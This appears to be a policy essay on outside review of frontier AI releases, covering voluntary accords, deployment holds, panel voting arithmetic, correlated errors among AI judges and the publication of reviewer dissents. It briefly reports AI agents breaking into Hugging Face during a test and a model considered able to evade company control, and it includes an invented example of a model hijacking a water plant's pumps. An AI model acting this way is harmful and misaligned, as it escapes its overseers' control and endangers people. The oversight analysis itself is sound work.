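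The committee is the most promising part of the accord for a reviewer with an unresolved objection, because a company's directors can stop a release. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The auditor's job is to check controls, not to approve models, so an auditor could find that every control worked as designed while a reviewer still thought the tests behind the safety case were too weak.

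On December 3, officials met with the six companies to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to hire its auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31. It is too early to judge how a committee handles a disagreement.

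Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed another voluntary pledge, the Paris call, in November. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems when things go wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

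#### The standards body

The standards body, whose working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still a plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed something like it in July and that OpenAI confirmed in September that the companies were working on it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

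According to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Establish AI Safety Organization* (Li, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, the planned body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting accidents, settle how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. Accreditation could help reviewers even if the body never blocked a model, because auditors would have less to fear from disagreeing with a developer that did not issue their license. This would work only if the three companies did not jointly control the licenses.

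According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the new body is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that supervises American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court. A body without government oversight would lack the appeal to the Commission. It would also need members willing to let it punish them, and companies that write their own rules have little reason to grant that power at the start.

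### Who should have the last word

Developers have some good reasons for keeping the release decision. Anthropic wrote in its Accenture announcement that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". If an evaluator could forbid a release, it would presumably share the blame for the ones it allowed, and a developer could use its approval to deflect responsibility. Developers also know more about their models than outside evaluators do, and they cannot publish everything relevant to the decision. Anthropic explained in October that some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the details and report their conclusions.

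The limits of evaluation science are another reason for caution about a veto. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Researchers who do this work told NPR that results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, called evaluation of complex systems "a mess". A veto based on a bad test could keep a safe and useful model off the market. Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' staff.

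Critics mostly object to how much else the developer controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

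In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behavior on their own. Somebody must also have a duty to fix the faults, and there must be a way to report failed checks to the people affected. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators have accepted the wrong burden of proof, because a company may carry on until a third party shows that its system is dangerous.

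The uncertainty of the tests does not clearly favor the developers. If evaluators cannot reliably show that a model is dangerous, developers using similar tests cannot reliably show that it is safe. This is equally a reason to distrust a veto or a release based on a single test result. The argument from responsibility is stronger, but it only justifies leaving the decision with the developer, not letting the developer choose the reviewer, select the witnesses or leave an objection unanswered.

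Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise that fits the companies' existing structures. A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to the evaluators, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Evaluators would still have no veto, but unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones would go to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

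Companies could adopt much of this without waiting for Congress. The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December. The contracts could give each auditor the right to meet the board committee without executives present, and require the committee to answer any unresolved objection before the company releases the model.

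## Should an unresolved objection block deployment by default?

An auditor may win the right to an answer from a company's board, but the model could already be on sale by the time the answer arrives. The default rule decides this, and the institutions described so far disagree about it. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, while Davis-Besse, which already had its license, could run until the NRC ordered it to stop. A law or company policy for frontier models could choose from at least five defaults:

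| Default | What happens while the objection stands |
|---|---|
| Absolute veto | The developer cannot deploy the model until the reviewer withdraws the objection |
| Hold that lapses | Deployment waits for a fixed period, then goes ahead unless someone with authority confirms the objection |
| Hold for severe objections only | Deployment waits if the objection concerns a listed kind of severe harm |
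| Restricted release | The developer can deploy to fewer users or with fewer capabilities |
| Release with public reasons | The developer can deploy if it publishes its reasons for rejecting the objection |

### The case for holding the model

Because a delay is temporary and some of the harm from a bad release is permanent, it makes sense to risk an unnecessary delay more often than a bad release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or undo an epidemic that someone started with the model's help.

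A hold also puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they understand their systems and keep each risk below a threshold set by a regulator, even when there is no clear evidence of danger. The paper's illustrative thresholds are one in 100,000 for a major biological weapons threat or a widespread loss of human control, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Under such a rule, a reviewer who shows that the developer's tests were weak doesn't also have to show that the model is dangerous, because the developer has not yet proved its claim.

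Wasil and colleagues also treat poor understanding of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the Challenger space shuttle disaster and warned that when equipment behaves in a way its designers didn't expect, the absence of a catastrophe so far does not guarantee that none will happen. METR took some reassurance from the weeks that people had used Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident, but Feynman's warning limits how much reassurance those weeks can provide.

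*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers were already approaching their own limits. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The article argues that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", and that governments, academics and civil society groups should help set thresholds beyond which nobody releases a model. It also recommends that those thresholds include a margin of safety, because the measurements are uncertain.

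Finally, a hold gives the developer a reason to answer. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug companies, which cannot sell anything without approval, with large technology firms, which can budget for fines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would want for itself, so a veto leads the firm to do more testing. It adds that a firm wants a good reputation with a regulator that will review its future products. The findings in the Harvard study that got no specific public response came from an industry without that incentive.

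None of this implies that one reviewer should have a veto. Affirmative safety requires the developer to convince someone, but that can be a regulator who hears the reviewer's objection and rejects it.

### The case against

A hold also deprives users of a model's benefits. A model that finds security flaws could help criminals attack hospitals, but it could also help hospitals fix the flaws first, and a hold delays both. Restrictions can disrupt businesses that depend on a model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that after Claude Fable went offline for weeks and GPT-5.6 was delayed, nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

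A deployment hold that lasts until the evidence is conclusive might never end, because the science of evaluation may not be able to settle an objection in a reasonable time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky estimates that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He therefore thinks it unrealistic either to stop development until then or to postpone all regulation. He prefers that companies adopt rough safety rules now and revise them often.

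Very small risks are particularly hard to measure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run 300,000 realistic trials of whether a model helps to start an epidemic. A reviewer could therefore truthfully object to almost any claim that a model meets the thresholds in *Affirmative safety*.

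The FDA's veto relies on conditions that frontier AI doesn't meet. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug is an identifiable molecule, and that regulators know where to look for most of its likely harms, such as liver damage, and can see when a company is testing it. AI models are harder to define and their harms are harder to list. If a developer retrains its model slightly after a reviewer objects, somebody has to decide whether the objection still applies. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors considering an approval system for frontier AI, but also lists steps to pursue before governments apply one.

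Some reviewers will also object for strategic reasons, such as to hurt a rival, please a patron or win a concession on something else. Officials can abuse holds too, and the Cato Institute expects an agency with the power to impose them to punish companies that the administration dislikes. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but concedes that such a system would at least tie decisions to specific risks and guarantee due process. The risk of abuse is a better argument for published criteria and a right of appeal than for having no holds at all.

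Blocking deployment may also achieve little except moving customers to a competitor if that competitor releases an equally capable model a week later.

### Weighing the harm against the delay

These arguments all affect one of three quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the objection is right, $H$ the harm that a hold would avert if it is right, and $C$ the cost of the delay. The hold is worthwhile if

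$$p \times H > C$$

$H$ excludes harm that would happen anyway, so an objection that criminals could misuse a model is much weaker if they can soon use a similar model from a rival developer. The rival's model has much less effect on an objection that the first model deceives its users, because the rival's model may not have the same fault.

$H$ also has to allow for the possibility that the tests were poor but the model is harmless. Take the earlier objection about poor tools in hacking tests, with the same invented failure rates: 95% for a harmless model, and 10% for a dangerous one with good tools or 60% with poor ones. Suppose one such model in 20 is dangerous, and this one failed the tests. The chance that it is dangerous is then

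$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.6\%$$

if the tools were good. Replacing 0.10 with 0.60 gives about 3.2% for poor tools. So if the reviewer is right, the danger is nearly six times as high as the developer thinks, but the model is still probably harmless.

Suppose that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, and that a ten-day retest with good tools would catch such a model nine times in ten. If the reviewer is right, the hold averts an expected loss of $0.9 \times 3.2\% \times \$10$ billion, or about $290 million. If the reviewer has an even chance of being right, $p \times H$ is about $145 million. A ten-day hold is worthwhile if it costs less than that, but the same objection could hardly justify keeping a popular model off the market for six months.

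The developer is badly placed to make this comparison. It loses sales during the delay, but it might expect to pay only 5% of the damage, so it would count the $145 million as about $7 million. Some of its lost sales also go to rivals, so the delay costs the developer more than it costs society as a whole.

The rule breaks down when $H$ is enormous. If an objector claims that a model might kill all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, then a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of $80 billion. Almost any objection would pass, and strategic objectors would learn to claim a risk of extinction. An institution could require a minimum level of support before it multiplies probability by harm. For instance, the objector might have to identify a specific step in the safety case that fails and give some evidence of the failure.

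Short of that extreme, the standard should vary with the stakes. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimize the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual limit on that risk is 2.5%. A working version of the paper put the best limit at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, and below 2.5% for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer. A single default for all AI objections would probably also be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

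### How many objections it should take

The reviewers may also disagree with each other. The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied a similar problem with investment projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, such as markets, where it goes ahead if any one decision-maker approves it. They showed that hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

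If every safety reviewer has a veto, the review is a hierarchy, in which a model is released only if all of them approve. The AI industry as a whole is closer to a polyarchy, where one developer's approval is enough for a dangerous model to be released. Suppose four developers could each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's review has a 60% chance of stopping it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases such a model is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. This is the best argument for applying the same default to every developer.

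With two reviewers, the structures differ only in how they treat a "mixed review", meaning one approval and one objection. According to Sah and Stiglitz, such a project should go ahead only if projects with mixed reviews are profitable on average. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to 60% of flawed AI systems and 10% of sound ones. Then 48% of flawed systems and 18% of sound ones will get mixed reviews. If one system in 20 is flawed, about 12% of the systems with mixed reviews are flawed. Under Sah and Stiglitz's rule, it makes sense to hold these systems if holding a flawed one prevents more than about eight times the loss caused by a hold.

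Most safety panels have more than two members. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave a formula for committees of any size. They counted approvals, but it works equally well for objections. If each of $n$ independent reviewers objects with probability $q$, the chance of at least $k$ objections is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

For five reviewers with the same error rates as before, and one system in 20 flawed, the results are:

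| Objections needed to block | Flawed systems held | Sound systems held | Holds that are justified | Best rule if holding a flawed system averts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% | 11% | more than 82 times the cost of a hold |
| Two | 91% | 8% | 37% | 7 to 82 times the cost |
| Three | 68% | 0.9% | 81% | 1.4 to 7 times the cost |

Letting a single objection block deployment catches nearly every flawed system, but about eight out of nine holds are mistakes. Requiring three objections makes most holds correct but lets through nearly a third of the flawed systems. Requiring two is best for a wide range of stakes. This fits *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, which concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

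If exactly one of the five reviewers objects, the chance that the system is flawed is only 1.2%, lower than the 5% before anyone looked at it, because the other four examined it and found nothing wrong. This assumes that all five examined the same thing. If only one of them understands biology and that person objects to the biology tests, the others' lack of objections is not evidence that the system is safe, and the chance that it is flawed is about 24%. A panel of specialists should therefore give each member's objection much more weight within that member's own field.

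The arithmetic leaves out how reviewers react to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz showed that decision-makers in a polyarchy should be stricter than those in a hierarchy, because nobody will check what they approve. Safety reviewers with a veto might similarly object less readily than reviewers who need two colleagues to agree with them. If so, the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table would be smaller in practice.

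The model also assumes that all reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgment. If one of the five objected to everything for strategic reasons, a one-objection rule would block every sound system. If three objections were required, the share of sound systems blocked would rise from 0.9% to only about 5%, because at least two honest reviewers would also have to object mistakenly.

A safety reviewer can explain an objection instead of only voting yes or no. If the objection is that the testers used poor tools, the other reviewers can check. When four of them still disagree after considering the objection, their disagreement is better evidence against it than if they had never considered it.

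### When reviewers share blind spots

People working independently make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. Each of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99% of a million tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a hard problem lead everyone to make mistakes.

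AI safety reviewers are likely to share blind spots too, because many use similar tests and get their access to the model from the same developer. Suppose that a quarter of flawed systems have a fault that none of the five reviewers' methods can detect. To keep each reviewer's overall rate at 60%, let each catch 80% of the rest. The results change as follows:

| Objections needed to block | Flawed systems held, no shared blind spot | Flawed systems held, shared blind spot |
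|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 75% |
| Two | 91% | 74% |
| Three | 68% | 71% |

The strict rule, which gives each of five similar reviewers a veto, now catches hardly more flawed systems than the lenient one. It still holds 41% of sound systems, assuming that wrong objections remain independent, so it would delay many sound deployments for very little added safety.

A sixth reviewer with different methods would help much more. Suppose she catches 60% of all flaws, including the hidden ones, and wrongly objects to 10% of sound systems. If she alone objects, the system has about a 12% chance of being flawed, roughly ten times the figure for a lone objector on the independent panel. A rule based on the number of objectors would ignore her objection, even though her role is to catch flaws the others miss.

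Reviewers increasingly use AI models to help them judge, but the errors of different models are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI reviewers as those reviewers' mistakes become more alike. Using different types of AI judge may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two types.

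Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent information a panel provides. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 when they judged which of two answers was better, so together they counted as about 1.4 judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Five judges with the same correlation would count as about 1.5. The formula measures information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be correct. In fact, those three had the most accurate majority of any panel on one of the two datasets. Still, five AI reviewers that all approve a safety case provide much less reassurance than five independent experts would.

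If reviewers also share their false alarms, their agreement becomes weaker evidence of a flaw. In the extreme case, all five reviewers always agree, and only 24% of holds are justified, however many objections the rule requires.

### The five defaults applied to the hacking tests

An absolute veto would quickly end the dispute over poor tools if the reviewer accepts the results of a retest. It would work badly if the reviewer's complaint is that one catastrophe in 100,000 is too many, because that is a value judgment that a retest can't settle.

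A hold that lapses limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose one objection from the five independent reviewers holds a model for ten days, and a second extends the hold. Of 1,000 models, the first objection would stop about 439. The hold would lapse after ten days for about 316 of those, including roughly four flawed ones, and the other 123 would stay on hold. Under an absolute veto, all 439 would wait until a reviewer changed their mind. The person who confirms a hold should be neither the objector nor the executive who wants to release the model.

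A developer benefits from delay when a hold on deployment expires on its own, as it would with the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders. A developer that can wait ten days for the hold to end has little reason to hand over the test records. One remedy would be to pause the countdown until the reviewers have everything they asked for.

If only severe objections can hold up a model's deployment, somebody has to decide which are severe. It would be safer to list the severe types of harm in advance, perhaps using the categories in *Affirmative safety*, than to rank each objection as it arrives, as the NRC now does with dissents. The hacking objection would then qualify because a major cyberattack is severe, even if the reviewer cannot yet say how likely one is. The main drawback is that reviewers would have a reason to connect every complaint to a listed harm, so the institution would still need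 to require a minimum level of support for each objection.

A restricted release can be better than either a full hold or a full release. Suppose a ten-day hold would cost $200 million and avert $145 million of expected harm. Selling only to vetted customers during the retest might avert 90% of that harm, or about $130 million, while giving up 30% of the benefit of release, or $60 million. The restriction works in this case because the danger comes from unknown customers. It would help much less if the objection were that the model acts against its users' wishes, because vetted customers would face the same danger.

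Release with public reasons is the least burdensome default, and it suits an objection about a small or reversible harm. If users found that a chatbot sometimes gave bad travel advice, the developer could correct it the following week. If the objection were about the hacking tests, the developer's explanation would not stop an attack that happened before anyone had read it. The explanation could still help later reviewers, and publishing one is a sensible minimum where no other default applies.

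### Models that stay inside the company

A default that applies only to public release would not cover a developer's own use of a model before release. It would miss both the early Claude Opus 4 that Apollo warned about and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Internal use changes both sides of the comparison. A hold harms fewer people, so $C$ may be smaller, although the delay will increasingly hurt a developer that relies on the model for its own research. Whether $H$ rises or falls depends on the objection. Employees are much less likely than anonymous customers to commit crimes with the model, so the objection that a novice could misuse it matters less, at least while the weights are secure. The objection that the model might evade control matters more, because a model that works on the company's own code and computers may have far more access than any customer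 would give it.

The poor tools matter in both settings, because if better ones would show that the model can hack, it might also be able to hack its way out of the company's systems. An absolute veto could block the research needed to settle this, while publishing reasons does little for colleagues who will be working with the model tomorrow. Restricting what the model can do fits best here. The company could let it answer questions but not run programs, or run programs only on machines without internet access. A second reviewer could then decide within days whether to lift the limits.

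Outside evaluators often see a model only shortly before its release, when employees may have been using it for months. For unresolved objections to block internal deployment by default, the rule would have to apply earlier, from when the company first wants to give the model broad access to its systems. By then, at least one reviewer who doesn't report to the team building the model would need to see the safety case.

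A hold on internal use must still allow some use, because nobody can repeat the hacking tests without running the model. The reviewer should check how well the test machines are isolated before the tests begin.

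## Publishing dissenting reviewer opinions

A reviewer can lose a dispute and still help other people, provided they can read the objection. The NRC's safeguards committee publishes its letters routinely, but most institutions put limits on what comes out, when, and under whose name. Four existing systems set those limits differently:

| System | What outsiders can read | When | Whose name appears | What stays private |
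|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval file | Disagreements within the review team, and how the agency resolved them | Summary within 48 hours of approval, full file within 30 days | Staff who took part and consent | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) opinion | Committee members' divergent positions | After any re-examination | The dissenting members | Confidential business information |
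| American audit regulator's inspection report | Criticisms of an audit firm's quality control | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months | The audit firm | Criticisms that the firm has fixed |
| Listed company's report on a change of auditor | Disagreements with the departing auditor | Within four business days | The company and the audit firm | Disagreements too small to affect the auditor's report |

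### Drug regulators

Congress added the FDA's duty to publish its drug reviews to the law in 2007. Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*, requires the published summary to explain why anyone refused to concur, and a division or office director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final, so an official who overrules a dissenter cannot edit the dissenting review. The 30-day deadline applies to drugs with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, the FDA can wait until 30 days after the third public request for the file.

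MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the files of all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found a recorded disagreement in 42 of the files (24%). Most of these 42 included a dispute about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings or follow-up studies, but 12 included a dispute about whether to approve the drug. The FDA only has to publish these files for drugs it approves, so the figures leave out disputes that ended in refusal and cannot show how often dissenters get their way.

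The law also protects only what reviewers write down. In June 2019 the FDA announced that its reviewers had begun writing one joint document instead of separate reviews. TechTarget's *Disagreements Within FDA About Novel Drug Approvals Common* quotes the agency's view that this would give "a clearer description of our analysis". Flatiron, a health technology company, warned that the new document was considerably shorter and might lose useful content. Public Citizen requested anything that individual reviewers had written for the joint review of Balversa, a cancer drug, and sued when the FDA did not respond. The agency then said it had no such records. The FDA must still summarize disagreements, but outsiders cannot compare the summary with each reviewer's original view.

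Joint writing can also prevent a dissent from forming. In *Qualichem In Vivo*, scientists rated the same experiments by the same criteria and often disagreed. The paper warns that consensus procedures can favor strong personalities and that people hesitate to contradict the majority or the chair.

The EMA's committee for human medicines, which has a delegate from each EU country, also seeks consensus and votes if it cannot reach one, according to *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues*. EMA's *Guidance document on voting in the framework of discussion and adoption* requires the minutes or the opinion to name members with divergent positions, so unlike an FDA employee, a European dissenter cannot opt out of being named. If the company asks for a re-examination, the EMA withholds the names until the process ends, which probably spares dissenters some pressure while the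 committee reconsiders.

### Auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but decided early on not to name the audited companies, as PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* explains. According to PCAOB's *Remediation*, the Board initially withholds criticisms of a firm's quality control, such as its training and supervision of auditors, and gives the firm 12 months to address them to the Board's satisfaction. If the firm fails, the Board publishes the criticisms and adds the firm to a public list. The firm can therefore avoid embarrassment by fixing the problem, an incentive that the other three systems don't offer so directly.

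A firm can also contest findings before they come out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes a confidential process in which the firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the Board, which can change it, and another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the final version.

The post reports that inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the Board's members. The post suggests, admittedly as speculation, that the Board or the SEC removed some findings, but the audits may simply have improved. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody publishes how many draft findings were removed. An AI regulator could publish that number without revealing the findings'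 contents.

The rules on changing auditors address the risk that a company will replace its auditor with a more agreeable one. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company must file a Form 8-K when its auditor resigns or is dismissed. The company must report any disagreement from roughly the past two years that the auditor would have mentioned in its report had it gone unresolved. Under SEC staff guidance, the company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and must disclose any refusal to provide one.

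In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned while auditing the server maker Super Micro Computer. Capital Brief's *Super Micro Computer's auditor EY walks, citing integrity concerns* quotes EY's letter, in which the firm said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. Super Micro disagreed with the decision and said it did not expect to restate its accounts. Its shares fell 33%, according to the Associated Press's *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Investors quickly learned that there was a serious dispute, but not which side was right.

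The FRONTIER Act could use a similar rule, because it lets a developer replace an independent verification organization (IVO) that criticizes it. The developer would have to announce the change within days, list its disagreements with the old IVO from the past two years and ask that IVO for a letter. The rule would not cover disagreements with an IVO that the developer keeps, so the Act would need a separate requirement to publish those.

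### What publicity does to reviewers

The Federal Reserve provides the best-known evidence on how people deliberate when they expect the public to read their words. Its Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings for years to help staff write the minutes, and most members did not know that transcripts survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed. The Fed then agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay.

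In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the disclosure. They used software that sorts text into topics to measure what each member talked about. Because much else changed in the 1990s, they also compared newer members with longer-serving ones. Newer members had less established reputations, so a public record should have affected them more.

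When the committee discussed the state of the economy, the newer members began to cover more topics and cite more figures relative to their senior colleagues, which suggests that they were preparing harder. But when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they asked fewer questions and interjected less, which suggests that they had become more cautious about challenging others.

Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss of debate. This measure is indirect and does not show whether the committee set better interest rates. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008), an earlier study of the same change, found that members became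 less willing to voice disagreement.

The Fed published whole conversations, while the FDA publishes what reviewers wrote. A panel reviewing an AI safety case could discuss it in private and publish each member's final written opinion. Junior members could then ask naive questions without being quoted years later, but would still have to defend their conclusions in public. This might keep much of the benefit of publication while inhibiting discussion less, although the Fed study did not test it.

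AI evaluators may also feel pressure to conform because they have to worry about whether the developer will give them access to its next model, whereas a new member of the Fed's committee might worry about looking foolish in front of Greenspan.

### Whether a published dissent changes later decisions

There is little direct evidence on this. MacGregor and colleagues did not check what happened to the disputed drugs after approval. The FDA imposed follow-up studies or risk-management measures on 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute, but it did so at approval, before it published the dissents, and it often imposes such conditions on undisputed drugs.

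Advice given before a decision seems to matter more. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes a study by Lavertu and Weimer, who found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug, and did so faster, when a larger share of its advisory committee voted in favor. But the committee and the agency read much the same evidence, so the agency might often have reached the same decision without the vote.

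The eteplirsen case is discouraging because the FDA published Ellis Unger's objections when it approved the drug, yet later approved two more Sarepta drugs of the same type on a similar basis. In AI, the Harvard study of published evaluations found only one case that involved binding action.

A published dissent may have more effect on people outside the institution. A court can check whether an agency answered it, and another evaluator can repeat the disputed test. Neither is likely if they know only that somebody disagreed.

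### One dissent in three forms

Suppose one of five reviewers objects to the hacking tests in a safety case. The public might see any of these invented versions of her dissent:

- **In full:** "The testers stopped each attempt after 30 minutes and gave the model no debugger. With a debugger and four hours, it completed 5 of the 12 tasks it had failed. In one, it took over a water plant's pumps through a flaw in the login page. A dangerous model would fail the original tests about 60% of the time."
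- **Redacted:** "The testers stopped each attempt after 30 minutes and gave the model no [tool withheld]. With [tool withheld] and four hours, it completed 5 of the 12 tasks it had failed. [Description of an attack withheld.] A dangerous model would fail the original tests about 60% of the time."
- **Bare statement:** "One of the five reviewers did not agree that the safety case was adequate."

Publishing the full version would let another evaluator repeat the work and alert water companies to the flaw. Criminals could also learn from it which system to attack and which tool makes the model better at attacking it. The danger of describing a software flaw falls once companies have fixed it, so the reviewer could publish the full text later. A dissent that explained how a model had helped someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen might never be safe to publish.

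The redacted version keeps the argument. Readers can see that the tests were too short, how much the results changed, and what the developer has to answer. If the developer also removed the time limit, the "5 of the 12" and the 60%, claiming that its test methods are trade secrets, readers would learn little more than that the reviewer disliked the tests. None of those numbers would help a rival build a model, so a developer that claims commercial secrecy should have to identify the harm that publication would do.

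A bare statement that a reviewer dissented reveals nothing dangerous, but it can mislead. A lone objection means little if the other four reviewers examined the same tests and found nothing wrong, but much more if the objector is the panel's only hacking specialist. Readers can't tell which is the case. Adding the objector's field, the subject of the objection and whether the developer repeated the tests would solve most of this problem without helping an attacker.

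### Contracts and the developer's approval

At present, the evaluator's contract usually determines which version the public gets. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic with only narrow redactions, while Anthropic's lowest-level evaluators need approval to publish at all.

Letting developers decide which reports are published distorts the public record even if they never edit one. Suppose evaluators object to 30 of 100 models, and developers approve all 70 favorable reports but only 10 of the critical ones. The public then sees 80 reports, of which 12.5% are critical, when the true rate is 30%. Few people would notice the 20 missing reports, because many models never get an outside report.

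A better contract would let the developer request redactions but not refuse publication. It would list the permitted grounds, such as hazardous detail and specific trade secrets, and set a deadline of about two weeks. The evaluator would mark every redaction. If the two sides disagreed about one, someone with the necessary clearance who worked for neither would decide, and in the meantime the evaluator could publish the fuller kind of bare statement. Congress could require such terms. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves redaction to the developer and exempts the government's copies from public records requests.

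A developer could still decline to renew the contract, so evaluators who hope for more work may soften their criticism. Those who expect press coverage may dwell on the most alarming scenario. The FDA's ban on altering final reviews suggests a partial remedy. The published dissent should be the text that the decision-maker read, with any cuts marked, so that nobody writes one version for the company and another for the public.

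The regulator could delay publishing some objections, as the PCAOB does. An objection to the tests of a particular model is most useful on or before the day of release, but an objection to the developer's general practice, such as always giving testers too little time, will still matter for the next model. The regulator could withhold this second type to encourage the developer to fix the problem. The PCAOB's twelve months would be too long, because a developer might release several models in that time, so the deadline might be 60 days or the next release, whichever came sooner.

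### Naming the dissenter

Naming dissenting reviewers helps readers judge their objections, because readers can check whether a reviewer has relevant expertise, works for a rival or has a financial interest in the outcome. Reviewers who have to sign their objections may also be less likely to object for strategic reasons. Publicity can protect dissenters too, since a company that drops a well-known critic will have to answer questions about it, but may be able to drop an unknown one quietly.

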